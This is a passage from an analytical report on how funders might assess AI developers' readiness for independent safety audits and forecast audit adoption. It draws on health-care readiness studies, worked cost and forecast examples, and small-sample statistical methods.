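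- In the first month, each site chose a lead pharmacist and formed a team, and coaches explained the process.
- Over the next three months, the teams answered a 67-item questionnaire covering 17 parts of the model, such as leadership and whether the new service had a champion. Researchers sent each team a colour-coded report on its strengths and weaknesses, which the team discussed with its coach.
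- In the fifth month, the teams sorted their problems by how much they mattered and how feasible they were to fix, then wrote an action plan.
- For the last four months, they carried out the plan, with a monthly call from the coach.

The questionnaire alone would have made the sites look almost fully prepared. The average scores were 5.75 for general capacity, 5.72 for motivation and 5.53 for capacity specific to the new service, on a scale from 1 to 7 where the researchers counted 4.5 or more as high. If the donor had required at least 4.5 on all three, seven of the eight remaining sites would have passed.

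But the coaches found further problems when they discussed the results with the teams. All but one site made it a priority to fit the service into daily operations, for example by arranging billing or tracking patients' data. Five needed more support from managers, doctors or others. After four months, the sites had completed 8 of their 34 planned actions, all at just three sites. They were still working on 23 and had not started 3.

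The teams had 4 to 11 members, but only one to three people in each took full part in all the readiness work. One pharmacist felt uncomfortable even showing the assessment to colleagues because it would give them more to do. Staff at an AI developer might feel the same about giving colleagues a long questionnaire in the weeks before a release.

The sites valued the coaching, and some produced useful things such as staffing plans and billing methods. But Livet and colleagues had no comparison group, so they cannot show whether the sites would have done worse without the nine months of preparation. The assessment determined what help the sites received but did not affect whether they could take part. *Evaluating Competence by Design as a Large System Change Initiative* reports that the Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons of Canada similarly used the model to find out what support and infrastructure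 each training programme needed when it changed how it trains specialists.

### The Safer Patients Initiative

The UK's Safer Patients Initiative shows what can happen when a funder selects for something like readiness. The Health Foundation, a British charity, funded the programme, and the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, an American non-profit, designed it. Hospitals changed working practices in four clinical areas and tried to make safety part of how managers ran the organisation. Four hospital organisations, one in each UK country, took part in the first phase from 2004 to 2006, and another 20 joined in the second.

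The Health Foundation chose the first four through a competition, judging bids on the leaders' commitment, on capacity and capability, and on openness, transparency and communication. These criteria cover much of R=MC², although the competition predates that model by about ten years. Openness would be especially relevant to AI audits, because a developer that hides bad results from its own board is unlikely to show them to outsiders.

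Susan Burnett and colleagues later studied readiness at the four organisations. They surveyed and interviewed senior executives, programme coordinators and the people in charge of each clinical area, and examined how participants' views of readiness related to their views of the programme's impact. Torijano (2010) summarised the study on a patient safety blog and called it preliminary. According to that summary, the researchers concluded that organisations should assess their readiness before starting such a programme and spend time preparing their infrastructure, processes and culture.

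That advice is sensible, but the study is weak evidence that readiness predicts success. Participants described their earlier readiness when they already knew how the work had gone, so the halo effect may have shaped their answers. The same people also judged the results. All four organisations had won the competition, so the researchers could not see how a hospital with weak leadership or little capacity would have done.

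An independent evaluation compared the four hospitals in the programme with 18 others. *Defining and Measuring Organizational Transformation in Health Care* reports that only 1 of 11 changes in staff-survey measures favoured the programme hospitals. That measure was organisational climate, which includes how positively staff feel about communication and innovation, according to *Do large-scale hospital- and system-wide interventions improve patient outcomes*. The second phase also had little effect on the staff survey. Its evaluators noted that care was improving across the National Health Service anyway, probably because of other safety policies, and that this improvement may have hidden some of the programme's effect.

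Selecting hospitals by competition therefore did not guarantee that they would improve clearly more than others. The selection criteria may still have been good, since less committed hospitals might have achieved even less. To find out, the Health Foundation would have needed to score every bidder before the programme and follow the unsuccessful ones too. A funder of AI safety programmes could do this cheaply by recording all applicants' scores and choosing by lottery among those close to the pass mark. If applicants just above and just below the pass mark did equally well, the funder would know that the pass mark was wrong or that the test was no use.

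### A worked readiness gate

A readiness gate is a rule that a funder pays only for organisations that pass an assessment. To see when one is worthwhile, suppose 100 organisations apply for money to host an audit, and 40 of them would fix the main problems the auditors found. The assessment passes 70% of those 40 and wrongly passes 40% of the other 60. These figures are invented, and the mixed evidence on readiness questionnaires does not show that a real assessment would do this well.

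| | Would succeed | Would fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and gets a grant | 28 | 24 | 52 |
| Fails and gets nothing | 12 | 36 | 48 |
| All applicants | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The gate raises the success rate among funded organisations from 40% to 54%, but it excludes 12 that would have succeeded. Whether this is a good trade depends on what a success is worth. Suppose each grant is $500,000, which is within the rough estimate for a basic frontier AI audit. Funding everyone costs $50 million, and funding only those that pass costs $26 million. Abandoning the gate would therefore cost another $24 million, or $2 million for each of the 12 extra successes.

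The gate is the best choice if a success is worth between about $930,000 and $2 million to the funder. Below that range, the gate wastes money, because each of its 28 successes costs about $930,000. Above it, the funder should pay for all 100 applicants and accept the failures. Testing at $25,000 per applicant would add $2.5 million and narrow the range to between about $1.02 million and $1.79 million.

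Failures can also do harm beyond wasting the grant. A developer might host auditors, ignore their findings and still tell customers that it has been audited. If each failure did $200,000 of harm, the gate would prevent 36 failures and $7.2 million of harm. Leaving aside the cost of testing, funding everyone would then be the better choice only if each success were worth more than $2.6 million.

The case for funding only organisations that pass the test is stronger when the budget is fixed. With $26 million, a funder could give grants to 52 applicants at random and expect about 21 successes. If all 52 had passed the test, it could expect about 28, ignoring the cost of testing. After paying for the tests, it could fund 47 organisations that passed and expect about 25.

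Each organisation's chance of success is fixed in these calculations, but coaching might improve it. A quarter of the 48 rejected applicants would have succeeded. If a success is worth $1.5 million, a grant to one of them has an expected value of $375,000, less than its cost. At an extra cost of $100,000 for coaching, an applicant would be worth funding if coaching raised its chance of success from 25% to more than 40%.

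Coaching could plausibly build readiness in an organisation like Serenity, whose staff wanted the change but lacked specific things that money and advice could supply. It would be less likely to help a developer whose chief executive does not want outsiders to see its incident reports. A funder deciding whether to reject or coach an applicant should therefore look first at why the applicant scored badly. Building readiness also takes time. The Wisconsin sites had finished less than a quarter of their planned actions after four months, and a frontier developer may release several models in that time.

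### When money depends on the answers

Applicants have a reason to give flattering answers if a good score brings them money. They can easily guess the best answer to a question such as whether leaders support the change, and an outsider would struggle to prove that answer false. Scores can also be too high without anyone lying, because leaders sometimes rate readiness higher than their staff do.

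Scott Birkeland and colleagues combined 33 studies in 2006 and found that job applicants rated themselves about 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness than non-applicants rated themselves. Organisations applying for grants may behave differently, but they also have a reason to present themselves favourably.

If everyone exaggerates, a gate loses most of its value. Suppose that, because organisations inflate their answers, the gate in the worked example admits 95% of those that would succeed and 85% of the rest. The funder would pay for 89 organisations, of which 38 (43%) would succeed, hardly better than the 40% success rate with no gate.

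Documents are harder to exaggerate than opinions, so a funder assessing how well a developer handles incidents could ask for its incident log for the past six months, showing who closed each case and when. Staff can tidy up a log, but inventing one that matches emails, code changes and other people's memories takes much more work. The funder should choose the period and give little notice. Good records may still show only that the developer is good at record-keeping, so the funder also needs to talk to the people who did the work.

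Interviewing staff at several levels can reveal disagreements that a single form would miss. For example, a vice-president may say that engineers will have a month free for the audit when the engineers have never heard of it. Miake-Lye and colleagues reviewed 29 uses of readiness questionnaires and found that 14 were combined with other data, commonly from interviews or further surveys. The funder should choose whom to interview, because managers may otherwise offer their most enthusiastic staff. It should also promise not to repeat individual answers to employers.

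A funder can also discourage exaggeration by paying in stages. It might pay a fifth of the grant when the developer signs an agreement with an assessor, another two-fifths when the assessor confirms that it has the promised access, and the rest when an outsider has checked that the problems found were fixed. An applicant that overstated its readiness would then lose most of the money. But a small developer may need cash at the start to hire the person who arranges the access. The final payment should depend on fixing the problems, never on a favourable report, or the developer will have a reason to pressure the assessor.

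Readiness can change during a project, so a funder can also repeat the assessment halfway through, then offer help or hold back a payment. But if money depends on the second set of answers, staff will learn to inflate those too. The funder could instead promise that a low score will lead to more coaching and never to a smaller grant. Some recipients might then exaggerate their problems to get more help, but the funder would probably still get more honest answers.

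### Who pays for AI safety programmes and their assessors

A small developer might need a grant to organise its records or train staff before an audit, and a readiness assessment like R=MC² could help a funder decide how to spend that grant. The largest developers do not need such grants, so public or charitable funders would probably achieve more by paying independent assessors to examine them.

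Some funds support neither purpose directly. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund began in 2023 with more than $10 million, largely for independent research. In 2025 the British government announced £11 million for new ways of testing and assuring AI systems, and the UK AI Security Institute also gives research grants. Reviewers of these applications have to judge whether a research team can do the work, not whether a developer will open its files and act on what auditors find. It is unclear whether any AI safety funder gives applicants a formal readiness score.

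More money is now going to assessors. In 2024, a philanthropic project gave roughly $38 million for work by METR and the research organisation RAND on tests for dangerous capabilities. METR's share was about $17 million, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In August 2026, METR announced $71 million in commitments, about four times its share of the 2024 funding.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. They may invest less than they expect, and the capacity could include many things besides audits of Anthropic. The announcement also says that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

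Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for now, but says that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that METR would use its own funding for its work at Anthropic. The experiment with factory audits in Gujarat suggests that METR's arrangement better protects its independence, but METR can keep working this way only while donors are willing to fund it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model.

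Assessors that refuse developers' money can still face doubts about their independence. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Koivula and Tlaie list other conflicts among an assessor's employees, who may own shares in a company they examine, particularly if they used to work there and cannot yet sell, or may hope to work there later. R=MC² has no component for independence, so a funder using it to choose assessors would need to check separately who owns shares in which companies and where former staff have gone.

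Assessors' capacity depends on hiring as well as money. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that the organisation has struggled to hire enough researchers despite its recent fundraising. A developer could therefore pass a readiness check, receive its grant and still wait months for an assessor with staff to spare. Until more people learn to do this work, a funder may get more audits by paying to train assessors than by preparing another developer to be audited.

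## Making a forecast when there are only a dozen developers

Funders, insurers and regulators may want to know how likely a particular developer is to accept an audit. Researchers usually answer such questions with logistic regression, which uses many past cases to estimate how much each feature, such as a leader's public promise, changes the chance of adoption. The method suits studies of thousands of factories, but there are too few leading AI developers for it to be reliable. Of twelve, only Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly announced agreements by late November 2026.

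### Why the usual regression fails

A common rule in medical research is to have at least ten events per feature, where events are cases in the smaller outcome group. Testing one feature each for leadership, readiness, prior practice and outside pressure would therefore take at least 40 developers that had adopted audits and 40 that had not. With only two adopters, there would be half an event per feature. In *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016) argue that the evidence for ten as the exact number is weak. But in some of their simulations with 6 to 10 events per feature, ordinary regression still exaggerated a feature's coefficient (its estimated effect) by about 8% on average and 31% in the worst case.

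The features also tend to occur together. Anthropic and OpenAI both have chief executives who promised embedded evaluators, long experience with outside testers, and businesses that depend on selling AI. If the same companies have all three features, a forecaster cannot calculate which one mattered. Van Smeden and colleagues found in their simulations that correlated features did not make the exaggeration worse, but they tested only correlations up to 0.25. The correlations between these features among AI developers are probably much stronger.

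Regression fails when a feature perfectly divides adopters from non-adopters, a problem statisticians call separation. For example, a leader's specific promise separated Anthropic and OpenAI, which signed agreements, from Google, Meta and xAI, which had announced none. Regression is fitted by finding the coefficient that makes the observed data most probable. With separation, a larger coefficient always fits slightly better, so there is no finite best value and the software stops at an arbitrary point. In one simulation by van Smeden and colleagues, with eight cases and a true coefficient of about 1.4, the average error ranged from about 0.86 to 41 depending on the software's stopping rules.

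When a predictor perfectly splits a sample by outcome, it is often just luck. In a simulation where the treatment had no effect, *Randomization-based Inference for MCP-Mod* (2024) found this pattern, called complete separation, in 18% of samples of 49, 3% of samples of 98 and none of 490. In *Bring More Data!*, Šinkovec, Geroldinger and Heinze (2019) describe a study of European birds that initially found no intestinal parasites in any of 17 seed-eating birds. After the researchers collected more data, 2 of 30 had them. Researchers studying leading AI developers can't collect many more cases.

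Some researchers respond to separation by dropping features until the regression works. This usually removes the strongest predictors, as Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008) point out in *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models*.

### How little twelve cases can prove

Suppose six of twelve developers have a certain feature. Five of those six adopt audits, but only one of the other six does. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a pattern at least this uneven if the feature makes no difference.

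If five of the six developers with a feature adopt audits and only one of the six without it does, the adoption rates are 83% and 17%, but the difference is not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. There are 924 ways to choose which six of the twelve developers adopt. In 37 of them, at least five adopters have the feature, and in another 37, at most one does. The two-sided p-value is therefore 74/924, or 0.08.

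If the rates were the same among 24 developers, the p-value would be about 0.003. With twelve, one company can change whether the result is statistically significant. If the sixth developer with the feature had also adopted, the p-value would have been 0.015. The rule about executives' promises was right in all five cases, but its p-value is still 0.10, because picking two signers at random from five companies would be right one time in ten.

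Testing many features weakens the evidence further. A researcher who tested ten unrelated, useless features, each shared by six of the twelve developers, would have about a 57% chance of finding at least one pattern as strong as five against one.

### Corrected regression and evidence from other industries

Firth's correction penalises extreme estimates, so it gives a finite answer even after a perfect split. Šinkovec and colleagues explain that, for a single yes-or-no feature, it is equivalent to adding half a case to each combination of feature and outcome. For the five executives' companies, the estimated chance of signing becomes 83% (2.5 out of 3) instead of 100% after a specific promise, and 12.5% (0.5 out of 4) instead of zero without one.

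The correction needs no outside information, but it cannot make up for missing data. In simulations by Šinkovec and colleagues, it performed poorly with 80 cases when only about 10% had the outcome and the feature had a very strong effect. It also pulls forecasts towards 50%, which makes them too high when few developers adopt. *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026) describes a further adjustment that makes the average forecast match the observed adoption rate.

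In Bayesian regression, researchers combine the data with a prior, which is a description of how plausible different effects were before they saw the data. Gelman and colleagues recommend a default prior under which enormous effects, such as raising a probability from 1% to 99%, are unlikely. Researchers can instead use a prior based on evidence from other industries.

Suppose factory studies suggest that a feature doubles the odds of adoption, with a plausible range from halving them to multiplying them by eight. In the example with twelve developers, the odds are 25 times as high with the feature as without it. Combining the two gives an estimate of about 3 times as high, with a plausible range from roughly 1 to 11. A sceptic who started with an estimate of no effect, and the same uncertainty, would get about 2.

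Each forecast depends mostly on the prior, so the method's accuracy depends on how closely AI developers resemble factories. Researchers should therefore publish the results under several priors, including a sceptical one.

### Looking for combinations of features

Researchers can use qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) or the newer coincidence analysis to look for combinations of conditions that go with an outcome. They might find, for example, that developers adopt audits either when the law requires them or when they have both a willing leader and an experienced safety team. Researchers need to know each case well enough to decide which conditions it meets.

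*Coincidence analysis* (Whitaker, Sperber and colleagues, 2020) applied the newer method to HPV vaccination in 21 Swedish counties. An earlier regression had found that offering the vaccine in schools was the only factor that mattered. The new analysis suggested that counties reached high vaccination rates either by offering the vaccine in all schools or by offering it in some schools and having media coverage.

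The analysis also shows how quickly combinations of factors can outnumber cases. The 12 explanatory factors could combine in 6,144 ways, so the researchers kept only five and merged pairs to reduce the number further. Five models then fitted the data perfectly, and the researchers chose the one they found most plausible, partly because they thought online video might have discouraged vaccination. Even four yes-or-no features allow 16 combinations, which is more than the twelve AI developers.

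A pattern that fits a dozen developers perfectly may mean little. In *The Bootstrapped Robustness Assessment for Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, Gibson and Vann (2016) ran qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) on random data and recorded how often it returned a pattern. Requiring one more case for each combination of conditions roughly halved the odds of a false pattern, but a dozen developers would leave few combinations with even two cases. Gibson and Vann recommend running the same analysis on many random data sets of the same size and shape, which would show researchers how easily chance could produce their result.

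Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. Mkrtchyan and Thiem dispute the concern that QCA cannot distinguish random data from real data. In *The Double Bind of Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, Arel-Bundock (2022) found in simulations that QCA often needs large data sets to recover even simple causes, yet is very sensitive to coding errors, which are harder to avoid in large data sets. Baumgartner and Falk (2024) dispute his measure of accuracy in their paper, *Quantifying the quality of configurational causal models*. In an analysis of AI developers, a single miscoded company could change the result, and many of the companies' agreements may be private.

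### Asking experts in a structured way

Experts can consider facts that no data set covers, such as a lawyer leaving or a contract negotiation stalling. In the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), each expert researches the question and privately gives a best estimate with upper and lower bounds. The experts then see each other's answers, discuss the reasons for their differences, and give a second private estimate. An organiser combines the second estimates mathematically, so no expert has to agree with the most outspoken member of the group.

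Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested this with 76 participants and 14 questions about the future of the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and starfish numbers. Pooled estimates were almost always more accurate than individual ones, and discussion improved them further. However, the questions were about natural quantities rather than whether a company would sign a contract.

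A simple average or median of the experts' forecasts is a reasonable start. Giving more weight to experts with good records would be better, but this takes many test questions with known answers, especially when experts are estimating probabilities, as Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) explain in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*. Few comparable questions about AI audits have been settled. Averaging won't help if all the experts rely on the same press reports. The best-informed people may work for a developer or assessor, which could bias them or prevent them from saying what they know.

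### A worked forecast

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 30% chance that a developer will sign an audit agreement within six months, which is odds of 30/70, or about 0.43. All figures in this example are invented.

The developer has already let outsiders review its risk reports. Suppose 60% of adopters did this before signing, compared with 20% of non-adopters. Because such reviews are three times as common among adopters, the forecaster multiplies the odds by 3, raising them from 0.43 to 1.29, or a 56% chance. If the developer had not allowed such reviews, the forecaster would instead compare the 40% of adopters and 80% of non-adopters that had not allowed them. The starting odds of 0.43 would then halve, giving an 18% chance.

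The forecaster then learns of another feature that is twice as common among adopters as among non-adopters. If it is independent of the reviews within each group, the odds double to 2.57 and the chance rises from 56% to 72%. But if the feature is that the developer appears on an assessor's list of past partners, and it is listed only because of those same reviews, the list adds no information and the chance should stay at 56%. Many real features partly overlap, so the chance would fall between 56% and 72%.

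With so few developers, nobody knows these ratios precisely. The reviews would raise the chance of adoption to 39% if they were 1.5 times as common among adopters as among non-adopters, and to 72% if they were six times as common. A forecaster should publish a range like this alongside the main estimate.

### Keeping the forecast honest

The forecaster should write down the outcome and the deadline before starting. For example, the question could be whether Google or an assessor will announce, by 30 June 2027, a signed agreement giving a named independent assessor access to non-public information for an audit. "Will Google accept an audit?" is too vague. The forecaster should decide in advance whether a contract for model testing alone counts, and ask someone else to judge the result.

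A forecast may use only information available when it is made. This rule is hard to follow when researchers test a method on past events, because knowing the outcome can create a halo effect. Helfrich and colleagues cite research in which the effect produced correlations of 0.47 to 0.91 between very different traits. Researchers can reduce the problem by using dated documents and simple facts, such as whether a company had named an assessor by a certain day.

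After the deadline, the forecaster can calculate a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with adoption counted as 1 and non-adoption as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 72% scores 0.08 if the developer signs and 0.52 if it doesn't. Hanea and colleagues use a formula that adds the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles these scores.

The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards forecasters for stating what they believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 70% chance of happening can expect an average score of 0.21 by saying so, but 0.30 by claiming certainty.

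A forecast's score means little without another score to compare it with. A simple baseline is to predict that each developer will do what it did last time. This baseline could be hard to beat, since factories that accept one outside check are more likely to accept another. The table compares the two methods on six imaginary developers.

| Developer | Last time | Forecast | Result | Forecast's score | "Same as last time" score |
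|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Signed | 90% | Signs | 0.01 | 0 |
| B | Signed | 80% | Signs | 0.04 | 0 |
| C | Did not sign | 56% | Signs | 0.19 | 1 |
| D | Did not sign | 30% | Does not sign | 0.09 | 0 |
| E | Did not sign | 20% | Does not sign | 0.04 | 0 |
| F | Did not sign | 10% | Does not sign | 0.01 | 0 |
| Average | | | | 0.06 | 0.17 |

The forecaster beats the simple rule only because developer C changed its behaviour. If C had not signed, the forecaster would have scored 0.08 and the simple rule a perfect zero. It would therefore take several rounds of forecasts to establish which method is better. Both methods must cover the same developers and dates, because a forecaster who chose only easy cases would score misleadingly well.

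### When a forecast changes the result

A published forecast can change what developers do. If customers read that a developer is 90% likely to accept an audit, they may start to expect one, which makes it harder for the developer to refuse. A low forecast could embarrass a developer into accepting an audit, or reassure it that nobody expects one.

Research on ratings suggests that embarrassment can lead organisations to improve. Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel found in *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010) that companies with poor environmental ratings later improved more than companies with better ratings or none. But organisations can also raise their ranking without improving what it is supposed to measure. In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder describe American law schools that temporarily hired their own graduates to raise their employment figures.

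If a ranking gave credit for naming an outside assessor, an AI developer might sign a narrow agreement just to earn that credit. Naming an assessor would then be a worse predictor of whether a developer was willing to let outsiders see its files.

Publishing a forecast also makes it harder to score. Suppose a forecaster gives a developer a 20% chance of signing, and the developer signs to prove the forecaster wrong. The forecast scores a poor 0.64, even if it was a good estimate of what would have happened without publication. A forecaster can avoid this by leaving a time-stamped copy with a third party and publishing it after the deadline, but that doesn't help an insurer or regulator who has to decide sooner. One compromise is to publish only the expected total, such as two of six developers, and keep the forecasts for individual companies sealed until the deadline.
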